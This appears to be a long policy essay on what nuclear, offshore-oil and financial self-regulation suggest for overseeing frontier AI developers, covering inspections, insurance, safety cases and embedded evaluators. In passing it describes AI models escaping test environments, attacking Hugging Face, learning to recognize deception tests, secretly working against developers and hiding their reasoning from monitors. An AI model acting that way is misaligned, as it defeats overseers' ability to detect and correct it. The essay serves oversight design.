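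*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is a reply to Achiam by an AI safety researcher who used to work beside engineers building guidance systems and space instruments. Those engineers first specify exactly what a device must do and under what conditions. A sensor might have to report a quantity every so many milliseconds, within a set margin of error. The engineers then build a model that predicts the device's performance from the tolerances of its parts, and compare it with many test measurements. No one could write such a specification for an AI system whose job is to found and run an innovative company, because its value lies in doing things that nobody has thought of.

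A commenter on the post replied that developers could still make AI highly reliable at narrower tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time. The researcher compared this to testing a car at under 10 kilometers an hour on a dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. Engineers can reliably predict behavior in one setting from tests in another only if they understand the system deeply, and nobody yet understands AI models that well.

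Nuclear engineers have also made bad predictions. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recounts that it yielded 15 and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers could correct their calculation because the same physical laws applied to the next bomb. An AI developer that finds out why one model misbehaved can't be sure that the explanation will hold for the next model.

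New frontier models also arrive quickly. Most American reactors have run for decades with the same basic design, and INPO can leave years between full reviews, while OpenAI began testing GPT-6.1 Astra about seven months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes pre-release audits as aiming at a moving target, and adds that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

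The hardest difference to manage is that an AI model can act on its own. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tire on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. The slow valve in the earlier example and the corroded lid at Davis-Besse were hidden failures, but neither would have behaved better with an inspector watching. MIRI's engineer warns that AI training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Developers set traps to see whether a model will deceive them. If they then train the model until it passes, they may be teaching it to be honest or to recognize traps, and the test score would be the same either way. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of training, though a sufficiently capable model might recognize those too.

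These objections are strong against anyone who claims to certify that a model is safe, but they matter less for an inspector who wants to know whether a company is careful. INPO's teams spend much of their time on how people work. Without any theory of machine behavior, an inspector at an AI company could ask who receives an alert at night, whether an agent can switch off its own monitoring, and when someone last stopped a training run. But good answers would give less assurance than they do at a reactor. At Three Mile Island, an expert could work out from physics that the right response was to leave the pumps running, while AI developers may face warning signs for which nobody knows the right response.

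### Inspecting without taking secrets

INPO draws a third of each evaluation team from other utilities. An equivalent team at OpenAI would include six or seven engineers from Anthropic and Google, which neither OpenAI nor its competitors would accept. The information an inspector of AI training most needs, such as how a company trained its model and what went wrong during training, is also what competitors most want to know.

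The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' industry body, says that sharing safety information depends heavily on trust, because each participant both gives and receives. It warns against confusing this sharing with incident reporting, arguing that badly designed systems could harm the collaboration they are meant to support. The Forum has an obvious interest in keeping its members' information from regulators, but INPO makes much the same case for keeping its evaluations confidential, and the nuclear industry's record partly supports the argument.

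Hatz describes a study by Ding of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, with mixed success. Sharing more complex technology required more trust, because explaining it risked exposing sensitive information. If rival governments could sometimes do this, rival AI companies should be able to share simple safeguards, though perhaps not the methods closest to their products.

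Developers could also avoid the problem by using inspectors who do not work for competitors. Hatz reports that Manheim and colleagues and Stein and colleagues both suggest having private auditors, supervised by the government, examine a company's management and security, while public bodies take part directly in testing the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's agreement with four outside groups partly follows this approach. However, INPO's inspectors were persuasive because they came from companies that faced the same problems every day, and independent inspectors would lack that experience. Recently departed engineers could supply some of it if their former employers agreed not to enforce secrecy contracts when they talk to inspectors.

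This premise therefore fails for peers in the strict sense but may hold for independent experts. Those experts may not see enough, however, because the developer currently decides what to show them.

### The regulator behind the inspectors

The utility that ran Peach Bottom listened to INPO because the NRC could close the plant. No American agency has an equivalent license to withhold from an AI developer. State AI laws mostly require documents. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. The EU's enforcement powers are only a few months old.

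A new law could supply the missing powers, so this is the easiest of the five premises for governments to change, but they could not make it fully true. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them, and shutting the company down would not recall them. Hatz notes that nuclear power has no direct parallel to this. A regulator would also need staff who understand the systems, and most such people work for the developers. The first nuclear regulators had their own experts because the technology began under government control, whereas private companies have led the development of frontier AI.

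### Insurance in place of a regulator

Some proposals rely on insurers to do part of a regulator's work. Trout wants the law to make developers liable for "critical AI occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. As in nuclear power, liability would be strict (victims would not have to prove fault) and exclusive (only the developer would pay). It would also have a cap, and developers would have to buy insurance.

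Even without the cap, a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $500 billion of damage. Halving that chance would cost the company $80 million a year and spare the public an average of $250 million a year. The company itself would save only $25 million a year, because it cannot lose more than its $50 billion, so it would turn the precaution down. Trout gives $200 billion as an example of a level above which a higher cap would hardly make developers more careful. If the law made the company insure for that amount, a premium that matched the risk would be at least $200 million a year, and the precaution would halve it. The company would then save at least $100 million a year by spending $80 million.

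This works only if the insurer can tell that the precaution matters. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that it could, based on the record of insurance against hacking. In 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would push companies toward better security. But insurers lacked data on past attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods, so a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. Their questionnaires asked whether a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Schwarcz and Wolff report that most insurers ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue and industry. In the example above, such a premium would not fall when the company took the precaution, so the company would save nothing, compared with $25 million without insurance.

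They add that many businesses depend on the same few AI models, so one fault could cause thousands of claims at once.

Trout answers part of this. Cyber insurers kept their checks light for fear of losing customers to competitors. The insurers of a catastrophe would almost certainly have to pool their money, as American nuclear insurers do, and customers who must buy from a pool cannot shop around for a less demanding insurer. Nuclear insurers also have few accidents to learn from, so they estimate risk by working out how a plant could fail, which they can do because engineers understand reactors. AI insurers would need the same knowledge that inspectors lack, so compulsory insurance cannot make up for its absence.

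The sums also differ in scale. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty that combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the state and €300 million from member countries jointly. Trout's $200 billion is more than 100 times that total. An essay in Noema points out that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. It proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensating victims for their harm. Courts would have to impose them after smaller accidents, while the company could still pay.

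Insurers have so far mostly moved away from covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Most of these policies cover businesses that use AI, so the figure is weak evidence of whether insurers would join a compulsory pool for developers. Trout, Dattani and Kvist remain hopeful in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, but Dattani and Kvist founded a company that sells AI insurance services, and Trout advises it.

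### Whether a safety culture would follow

Even if all five premises held, the conclusion would not follow without a further step, because inspection and insurance do not create a safety culture by themselves. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) repeats Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system. A company can also lack the safety culture its industry is known for. In aviation, for example, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes Boeing's culture as a breeding ground for irresponsible decisions.

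Sociologists who study organizations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents call them high-reliability organizations. The original cases were a nuclear power plant, an air traffic control operation and a nuclear aircraft carrier. Their staff pay close attention to near misses, distrust simple explanations, keep track of current operations, train to recover from surprises, and let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank.

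*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of notes from about ten hours of reading, sorts the habits of high-reliability organizations by whether AI developers could use them. Tracking failures and auditing one's own practices should carry over easily. Letting experts decide is riskier, since the people who are best at building AI may not be good at imagining how it could go wrong. The larger problem is that an AI researcher may never find out about a mistake, or may learn of it years later from a model that someone else built, whereas a controller usually finds out within minutes and the whole crew learns from it. The notes do cite a hospital group that reported cutting its serious safety events to zero over nine years, but they treat the claim with suspicion.

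AI companies also have fewer routines that teach caution than other industries do. Pilots run through checklists before each flight and reactor crews rehearse emergencies in simulators, in both cases for hazards their industries already understand. Many AI researchers come from universities that favor openness or start-ups that favor speed. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* predicts that employees who do not believe in the risk will try to get around safeguards that slow them down. A company could hire and promote people who take the risk seriously, but competition gives it reasons to prefer those who work fastest.

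Time is another obstacle. American reactors took about a decade after Three Mile Island to halve their average risk of an unplanned outage. AI developers may go through a dozen generations of models in that time.

Every precedent described so far also began with an accident, and the people who responded had time to learn from it. If an AI system escaped human control altogether, people might not have that time. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* compares this to the Parker Solar Probe, whose instruments had to work the first time they entered the sun's outer atmosphere. They worked because the engineers understood them thoroughly, and the paper argues that AI developers are nowhere near that level of understanding. A smaller AI accident could still prompt reform, as Three Mile Island did.

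### What is easier for AI developers

Some differences favor AI. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, fewer than INPO's 22 member utilities. That makes it easier for them to agree on standards and harder for any one company to avoid scrutiny.

Software is also easy to copy and test. A developer can put thousands of copies of a model through simulated emergencies, but a utility cannot put its reactor through hundreds of real ones. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model tries to escape less than once in 100,000 runs, a developer needs about 300,000 runs without an attempt. That is expensive but possible, though the result applies only to situations like those tested.

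Copies could also check one another. A commenter on the same post suggested that if 99.9 percent of an AI system's copies behave well, developers could build reliable systems from them, much as societies build reliable institutions from unreliable people. But copies of one model are likely to share its faults. INPO and the NRC both failed to stop the corrosion at Davis-Besse, and they have far less in common than copies of one model do.

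Finally, software can cheaply record everything an agent does. At Texas City, an important instruction to the operator was missing from the log. AI developers can keep a complete log, but it is useful only if no agent can alter it and somebody reads it.

### The conditions side by side

The offshore column describes the American industry, and the AI column describes the position in late 2026.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Offshore oil | Frontier AI |
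|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, very large accidents | Met: one meltdown in about 4,900 reactor-years | Met: 79 losses of well control without a major spill before Macondo | Probably met: experts disagree widely, and no catastrophe has happened yet |
| Shared fate | Met: owners pay up to $158 million per reactor for another's accident | Met: insurance costs rose even for rigs unconnected with Macondo | Partly: new rules would bind all developers, but rivals can gain from one company's accident |
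| Known good practice | Mostly met: INPO has standards for 15 areas of operation | Partly: no rule covered the pressure test at Macondo | Partly: monitoring and containment are open to inspection, but nobody can reliably predict a new model's behavior |
| Inspectors with expertise and access | Met: utilities lend their own staff | Partly: hired auditors check safety programs | Partly: four outside groups will see some of OpenAI's systems, on terms it agreed |
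| Regulatory backstop | Met, though weaker since 2025: the NRC closed Peach Bottom but has cut inspections | Partly: audits are compulsory, membership of an industry body is not | Weak: state laws mostly require documents, and EU enforcement is new |
| Penalties from peers or insurers | Met: grades affect insurance costs | Weak: the industry's center can withhold a certificate | Not met: no inspecting body exists, and insurers are excluding AI damage |
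| Comparable, stable designs | Mostly met: a few reactor types that last for decades | Not met: rigs and wells vary | Partly: few developers, but new models within months |
| Accidents that leave time to learn | Met: Three Mile Island led to INPO within a year | Met: Piper Alpha and Macondo both led to new rules | Uncertain: the Hugging Face break-in allowed it, a worst case might not |

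## What the precedents recommend to AI developers and regulators

AI developers meet only some of the conditions under which peer oversight worked in nuclear power, so nobody can simply copy INPO. Most current proposals borrow parts of the nuclear, offshore or financial systems, and those systems' records suggest how each proposal could become paper compliance.

### An inspection body for AI

AI developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded. Its members share safety information and coordinate how they manage risk. Like INPO, it circulates lessons between companies, but it does not inspect its members as INPO does. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, adds that it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, and that xAI does not belong.

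A body closer to INPO would send teams into each developer for several weeks. Engineers who had recently left the developers could staff these teams, since no company would admit a rival's current engineers. The teams would study incident records, watch staff handle a simulated loss of control, and give each company a grade that its board, its insurer and the government could see. The American Petroleum Institute's record suggests that the body needs its own board and budget, separate from anyone who lobbies for the industry.

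In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies planned to create the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

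According to 李's Chinese summary, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the AI safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. On this plan, it would be more like the Center for Offshore Safety, which accredits auditors but sends no inspectors, than like INPO.

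The body would also start with gaps in its membership. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to join the first round of assessments, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The White House had considered a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The body therefore has no regulatory backstop, which is the condition with the broadest support in the industrial record.

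One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organization would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public concern. The best test of such a body will be how it treats its founders. If it publishes dozens of standards in its first three years but never finds that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic has failed to meet one, it is probably repeating the pattern of Responsible Care, which had not expelled any members by 2000.

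### A self-regulator under government supervision

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, wants Congress to supply the missing backstop. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms must join to trade securities. FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 firms and spends about $1.3 billion a year, raised from industry fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve its rules and can overturn its penalties. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the same comparison when he proposed a US-backed standards body in July 2026.

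Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join the Frontier Model Forum, which would become the self-regulator. For example, if a new model scored above a set level on a test of biological knowledge, the developer would have to run further tests before release. If it released the model without them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. Minor rule changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, but the agency would have a limited time to reverse them (60 days in FINRA's case).

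Compulsory membership would also prevent careful companies from losing customers to companies that stay out. The law could protect members from antitrust claims when they agree on standards, since oil executives worried about such claims after Deepwater Horizon.

Thomas acknowledges that financial self-regulators have had scandals. A 1994 scandal led the SEC to demand more public members on a governing board, and Bernard Madoff's fraud led FINRA to set up a whistleblower office. He thinks an AI self-regulator would be easier to oversee because it would have perhaps a dozen members. But a small membership also makes expulsion a less credible threat. FINRA can expel one broker and leave thousands in business, while a government that sees AI as a matter of national security would hesitate to close one of a dozen developers.

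The more likely problem is that the rules will come to require only what every member already does, as an industry representative said had happened to API's standards. The supervising agency could check for this by asking which members had to change something to comply with each new rule. If usually none did, the rules only record current practice.

### RAND's four models and competing certifiers

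Mitch and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, set out four ways to improve AI developers' security against theft and sabotage. These approaches could also be used for safety. The ratings in the table are their judgments.

| Model | Who checks | Strongest penalty | Security achieved | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government standards | Government inspectors and hackers, plus auditors | Suspension of operations | High | The NRC |
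| Authorization to sell to the government | Outside assessors | Loss of authorization | Medium | The proposal to write safety duties into offshore leases |
| Voluntary industry certification | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Public loss of the certificate | Medium-low | The Center for Offshore Safety |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody in particular | None | Low | API's voluntary practice before 2010 |

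The first model is also the hardest on the industry. Mitch and colleagues think the choice of model should depend mainly on how severe one believes the risk is, and that a belief in catastrophic risk may justify government control. The precedents support this view, though compulsory standards can decay too, as the NRC's did before Three Mile Island. The test in which government hackers try to break in is the hardest part to satisfy with paperwork alone. It would be a bad sign if the agency dropped those tests but kept the quarterly reports.

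Authorization for federal use has a different weakness. The government would assess the products it buys, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental models that nobody had yet bought. An assessor whose contract covered only commercial products would have had no reason to examine them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private certifiers instead of one. Developers could choose whether to join one and which. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers do by misusing its models. Ball wants certifiers to compete on cost, methods and standards, because nobody yet knows which approach works best. He would also have them examine the whole company instead of a single model, as INPO examines a whole plant.

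Certifiers may compete by being lenient, as cyber insurers did, whereas INPO's members had no rival inspector to turn to. Ball says his plan includes safeguards against this. Thomas describes a similar plan in which, after a serious lapse by one member, the certifier could lose its license and all its members their legal protection. That would create shared fate by law, but Thomas points out it would do little if a certifier had only a few members. California's pending SB 813 would also license private verifiers and leave participation voluntary.

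If competition were weakening certifiers' standards, the pattern of developers switching between certifiers would show it. Regulators should publish how often each certifier refuses or withdraws a certificate, and require a developer that switches to give its old reports to the new certifier. If developers regularly leave after a critical report, competition is rewarding leniency.

### Safety cases for training and release

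*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The main precedent is the British offshore regime, under which an operator must persuade a regulator before starting work.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, went further than most advocates had by saying that structured safety documents should be required before any large run of reinforcement learning continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and a grader rewards success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

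Under OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, developers should check training tasks for loopholes that reward cheating, store agents' records so that nobody can alter them, and let an urgent alert pause a run automatically (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). The guidelines do not cover release. By November 18, OpenAI said it was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to the public (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

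OpenAI still reviews its own arguments, and no outsider can reject them, which makes the arrangement more like the Nimrod aircraft's safety case than an oil platform's.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, thinks that building a safety case for highly capable AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. Engineers begin a safety case by drawing a boundary around the system and listing the conditions in which it will work, then argue that it is safe under those conditions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also define a safety case as an argument about a given context. This is hard to do for a general-purpose agent, because customers use it for tasks that its developer never listed.

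Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* against using safety cases to decide when AI development should slow down. He says nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In his view, reviewers under heavy commercial pressure would rely on loose judgment, and developers would carry on "with a stamp of approval". He also compares the plan to driving toward a cliff and intending to brake at the edge.

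Westover's first argument is strong against using safety cases to license very dangerous models, but weaker against requiring them for containment, because engineers know how to test whether a network is sealed. Anyone judging a developer's safety cases should ask how many led the developer to change or stop a run, and whether staff finished each one before managers made the decision. After an incident, investigators should check whether the safety case had listed the hazard involved.

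### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same promise.

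On October 15, Anthropic said it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, which will publish its conclusions (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

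OpenAI's four agreements, announced on November 16, are narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models secretly work against their developer (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of model behavior (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's arrangement to contract work.

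Evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo's team may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring in OpenAI before having a serious conversation (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

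The closest precedents for outside reviewers working inside AI labs are INPO's visiting teams and the NRC's resident inspectors. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". But a traditional INPO evaluation took about 20 people four weeks, including two of preparation, or about 80 person-weeks. Apollo's six people will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI. That looks reasonable for studying one question, but INPO examined a whole plant and came back regularly.

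Access matters more than numbers. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This right lets outsiders notice if the scheme decays. They should watch how often OpenAI refuses to confirm something, how much it redacts, and whether any finding delays a training run.

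Staff must also feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). One had been the technical contact for the groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the firings may make colleagues less willing to answer evaluators' questions.

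### Reporting incidents

State and EU laws already require developers to report serious harm. OpenAI has proposed that governments also agree on common severity levels and reporting thresholds, without licensing models (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*).

The precedents support reporting near misses as well, such as an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails. Warnings about relief valves sticking at other plants never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. HSE's leak database shows the value of counting events too small to be disasters. Developers could send full reports to a regulator and let it circulate the lessons without names, as INPO does.

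Incident reporting would deteriorate if companies treated a low count as the goal. They could then stop looking for incidents or define them more narrowly, and the falling total would look like progress. Embedded evaluators could check for this by using capture-recapture, the method biologists use to estimate fish populations, to estimate how many incidents were missed.

Suppose a developer logs 60 losses of control in a year, and evaluators searching separately find 20, of which 15 are on the developer's list. The developer seems to catch 15/20, or 75 percent, so the true total is about 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80. The next year the developer logs only 30. The evaluators again find 20, but only five are on the developer's list. The developer now seems to catch 25 percent, so the total is about 30 ÷ 0.25 = 120. Actual incidents have risen by about half, even though reported incidents have halved. The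 method assumes that the two searches are independent, so if both miss the same kind of event, as INPO and the NRC did at Davis-Besse, the true total is higher than the estimate.

### Authority to stop work

Since 2013, American offshore rules have given every worker the authority to stop unsafe work. A similar rule at an AI developer would let an engineer who saw a warning sign halt a training run first and argue about it afterward. OpenAI promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith, and tells managers to pass serious ones on. That is useful, but it still leaves a manager to decide whether to stop.

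Most justified stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. If a stop costs $1 million and an escape would cost $200 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 1 in 200. At that threshold, nothing will be wrong in 199 cases out of 200. A company that praises only the stops that turn out to have been necessary will teach its staff to wait until they are sure.

A record in which every decision to stop work proved necessary suggests that people are stopping too rarely, and a record with no stops is worse. An inspector could ask for the last ten stops and find out what happened to the people who made them.

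Rules alone will not be enough. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and wrote that people need to look beyond specific rules and laws and talk about culture. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and adds that determined companies can game any rule. The Deepwater Horizon survey supports their view, since many crew members thought colleagues feared reprisals for reporting danger.

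### What a board should see

An AI developer's board could misread refusal scores the way BP's executives misread injury rates. It should instead see how many times agents escaped test environments and out of how many runs, how long each escape went unnoticed, what share of agent activity nobody monitored, and which safety repairs were overdue. It also needs individual descriptions of the worst incidents, because at Texas City details were lost as staff combined reports on their way up to management.

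According to OpenAI's November account, an internal advisory group may review safety decisions and a board committee may oversee them. The word "may" allows bad news to stop before it reaches the board. Reports to the board have become a formality if they contain only averages, or if directors learn of an escape from the press. A board should also ask whether managers' bonuses depend on any of the reported figures, and whether anyone has removed one from the bonus formula, as BP did with its repair closure rate.

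### Prescriptive or goal-setting rules

Most of these proposals leave open whether the rules should be prescriptive or goal-setting.

The case for prescriptive rules is that ordinary inspectors can check them. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and recommends keeping records that nobody can edit, and both practices could become rules. An inspector could verify either in an afternoon, and a developer could not excuse a violation with a long argument.

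Developers can meet a prescriptive rule on paper and still be unsafe. The environment that OpenAI's agents escaped was supposed to be isolated, so a rule requiring isolation might have changed nothing. A better rule would require developers to regularly try to break their own containment, as OpenAI now does by having its strongest models try to escape.

Such rules can also lock in immature methods. Ball notes that many legal thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier, because lawmakers had set the thresholds before reasoning models existed. A law might also require developers to read the reasoning that models write out, which now helps them catch some misbehavior. That requirement would lose much of its value if later models stopped writing their reasoning legibly, but companies would still have to comply and could point to their compliance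 after an accident.

Lord Cullen chose goal-setting rules partly because they can adapt. They let developers use different safeguards and require them to look for hazards that no rule mentions. But someone must be able to judge each developer's safety argument. Industry insiders doubt that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, has enough expertise and money for its current job.

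OpenAI's proposal of November 30 combines the two. It calls for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each one (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means better prediction.

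OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that a number like this is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. According to a TechCrunch report summarized by InfoCom, outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

The offshore record supports a mix of prescriptive and goal-setting rules. Cullen kept prescriptive rules where engineers agreed on the answer, and American experts recommended a hybrid after Macondo. For AI, regulators could prescribe containment tests, protected records, monitoring and incident reports now, and revise these rules through a fast procedure like FINRA's. They should use goal-setting rules for the harder question of whether a model will behave safely, and refuse permission when reviewers cannot follow the developer's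 safety argument. If Westover is right, this would mean refusing every sufficiently dangerous model, and a government unwilling to do that should not present its approvals as evidence of safety. The government should also hire reviewers before it asks developers for documents to review.

### The cost of paperwork

Rules of either kind take up the time of people who could be doing safety research. The Kemeny Commission had the same worry about nuclear power. Tom's Guide repeats an estimate from a film that fewer than 200 people work specifically on AI safety, a doubtful figure but useful for showing the scale. If the industry releases 12 frontier models a year and each safety case takes five specialists two months, the cases use ten person-years, or 5 percent of the 200 people's annual time. Writing one for each of 60 large training runs as well would add 50 person-years, another 25 percent.

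Kierans and colleagues answer that good documentation can make companies safer and save them money by lowering legal risk and improving access to insurance. They observe that the aviation software industry still innovates under strict documentation rules. But their evidence is mostly about companies' legal and financial costs, and they offer little on how much time documentation takes from scarce researchers.

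The burden depends on the pace of development. OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow its releases, and a company that releases fewer models has fewer safety cases to write and more time to study each one. Some of the work is also research, because staff who must show that a monitor would catch a deceptive model have to test the monitor.

Other documents exist mainly because a law requires them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definitions of risk from California and EU law, and "in some cases" it covers models used only internally. The Hugging Face attack came from experimental models that OpenAI was still testing, so a complete framework with that scope could still miss them. Regulators who want to reduce paperwork should start with documents that nobody inside the company uses, which they can find by asking the people who wrote them whether doing so changed any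 decision.
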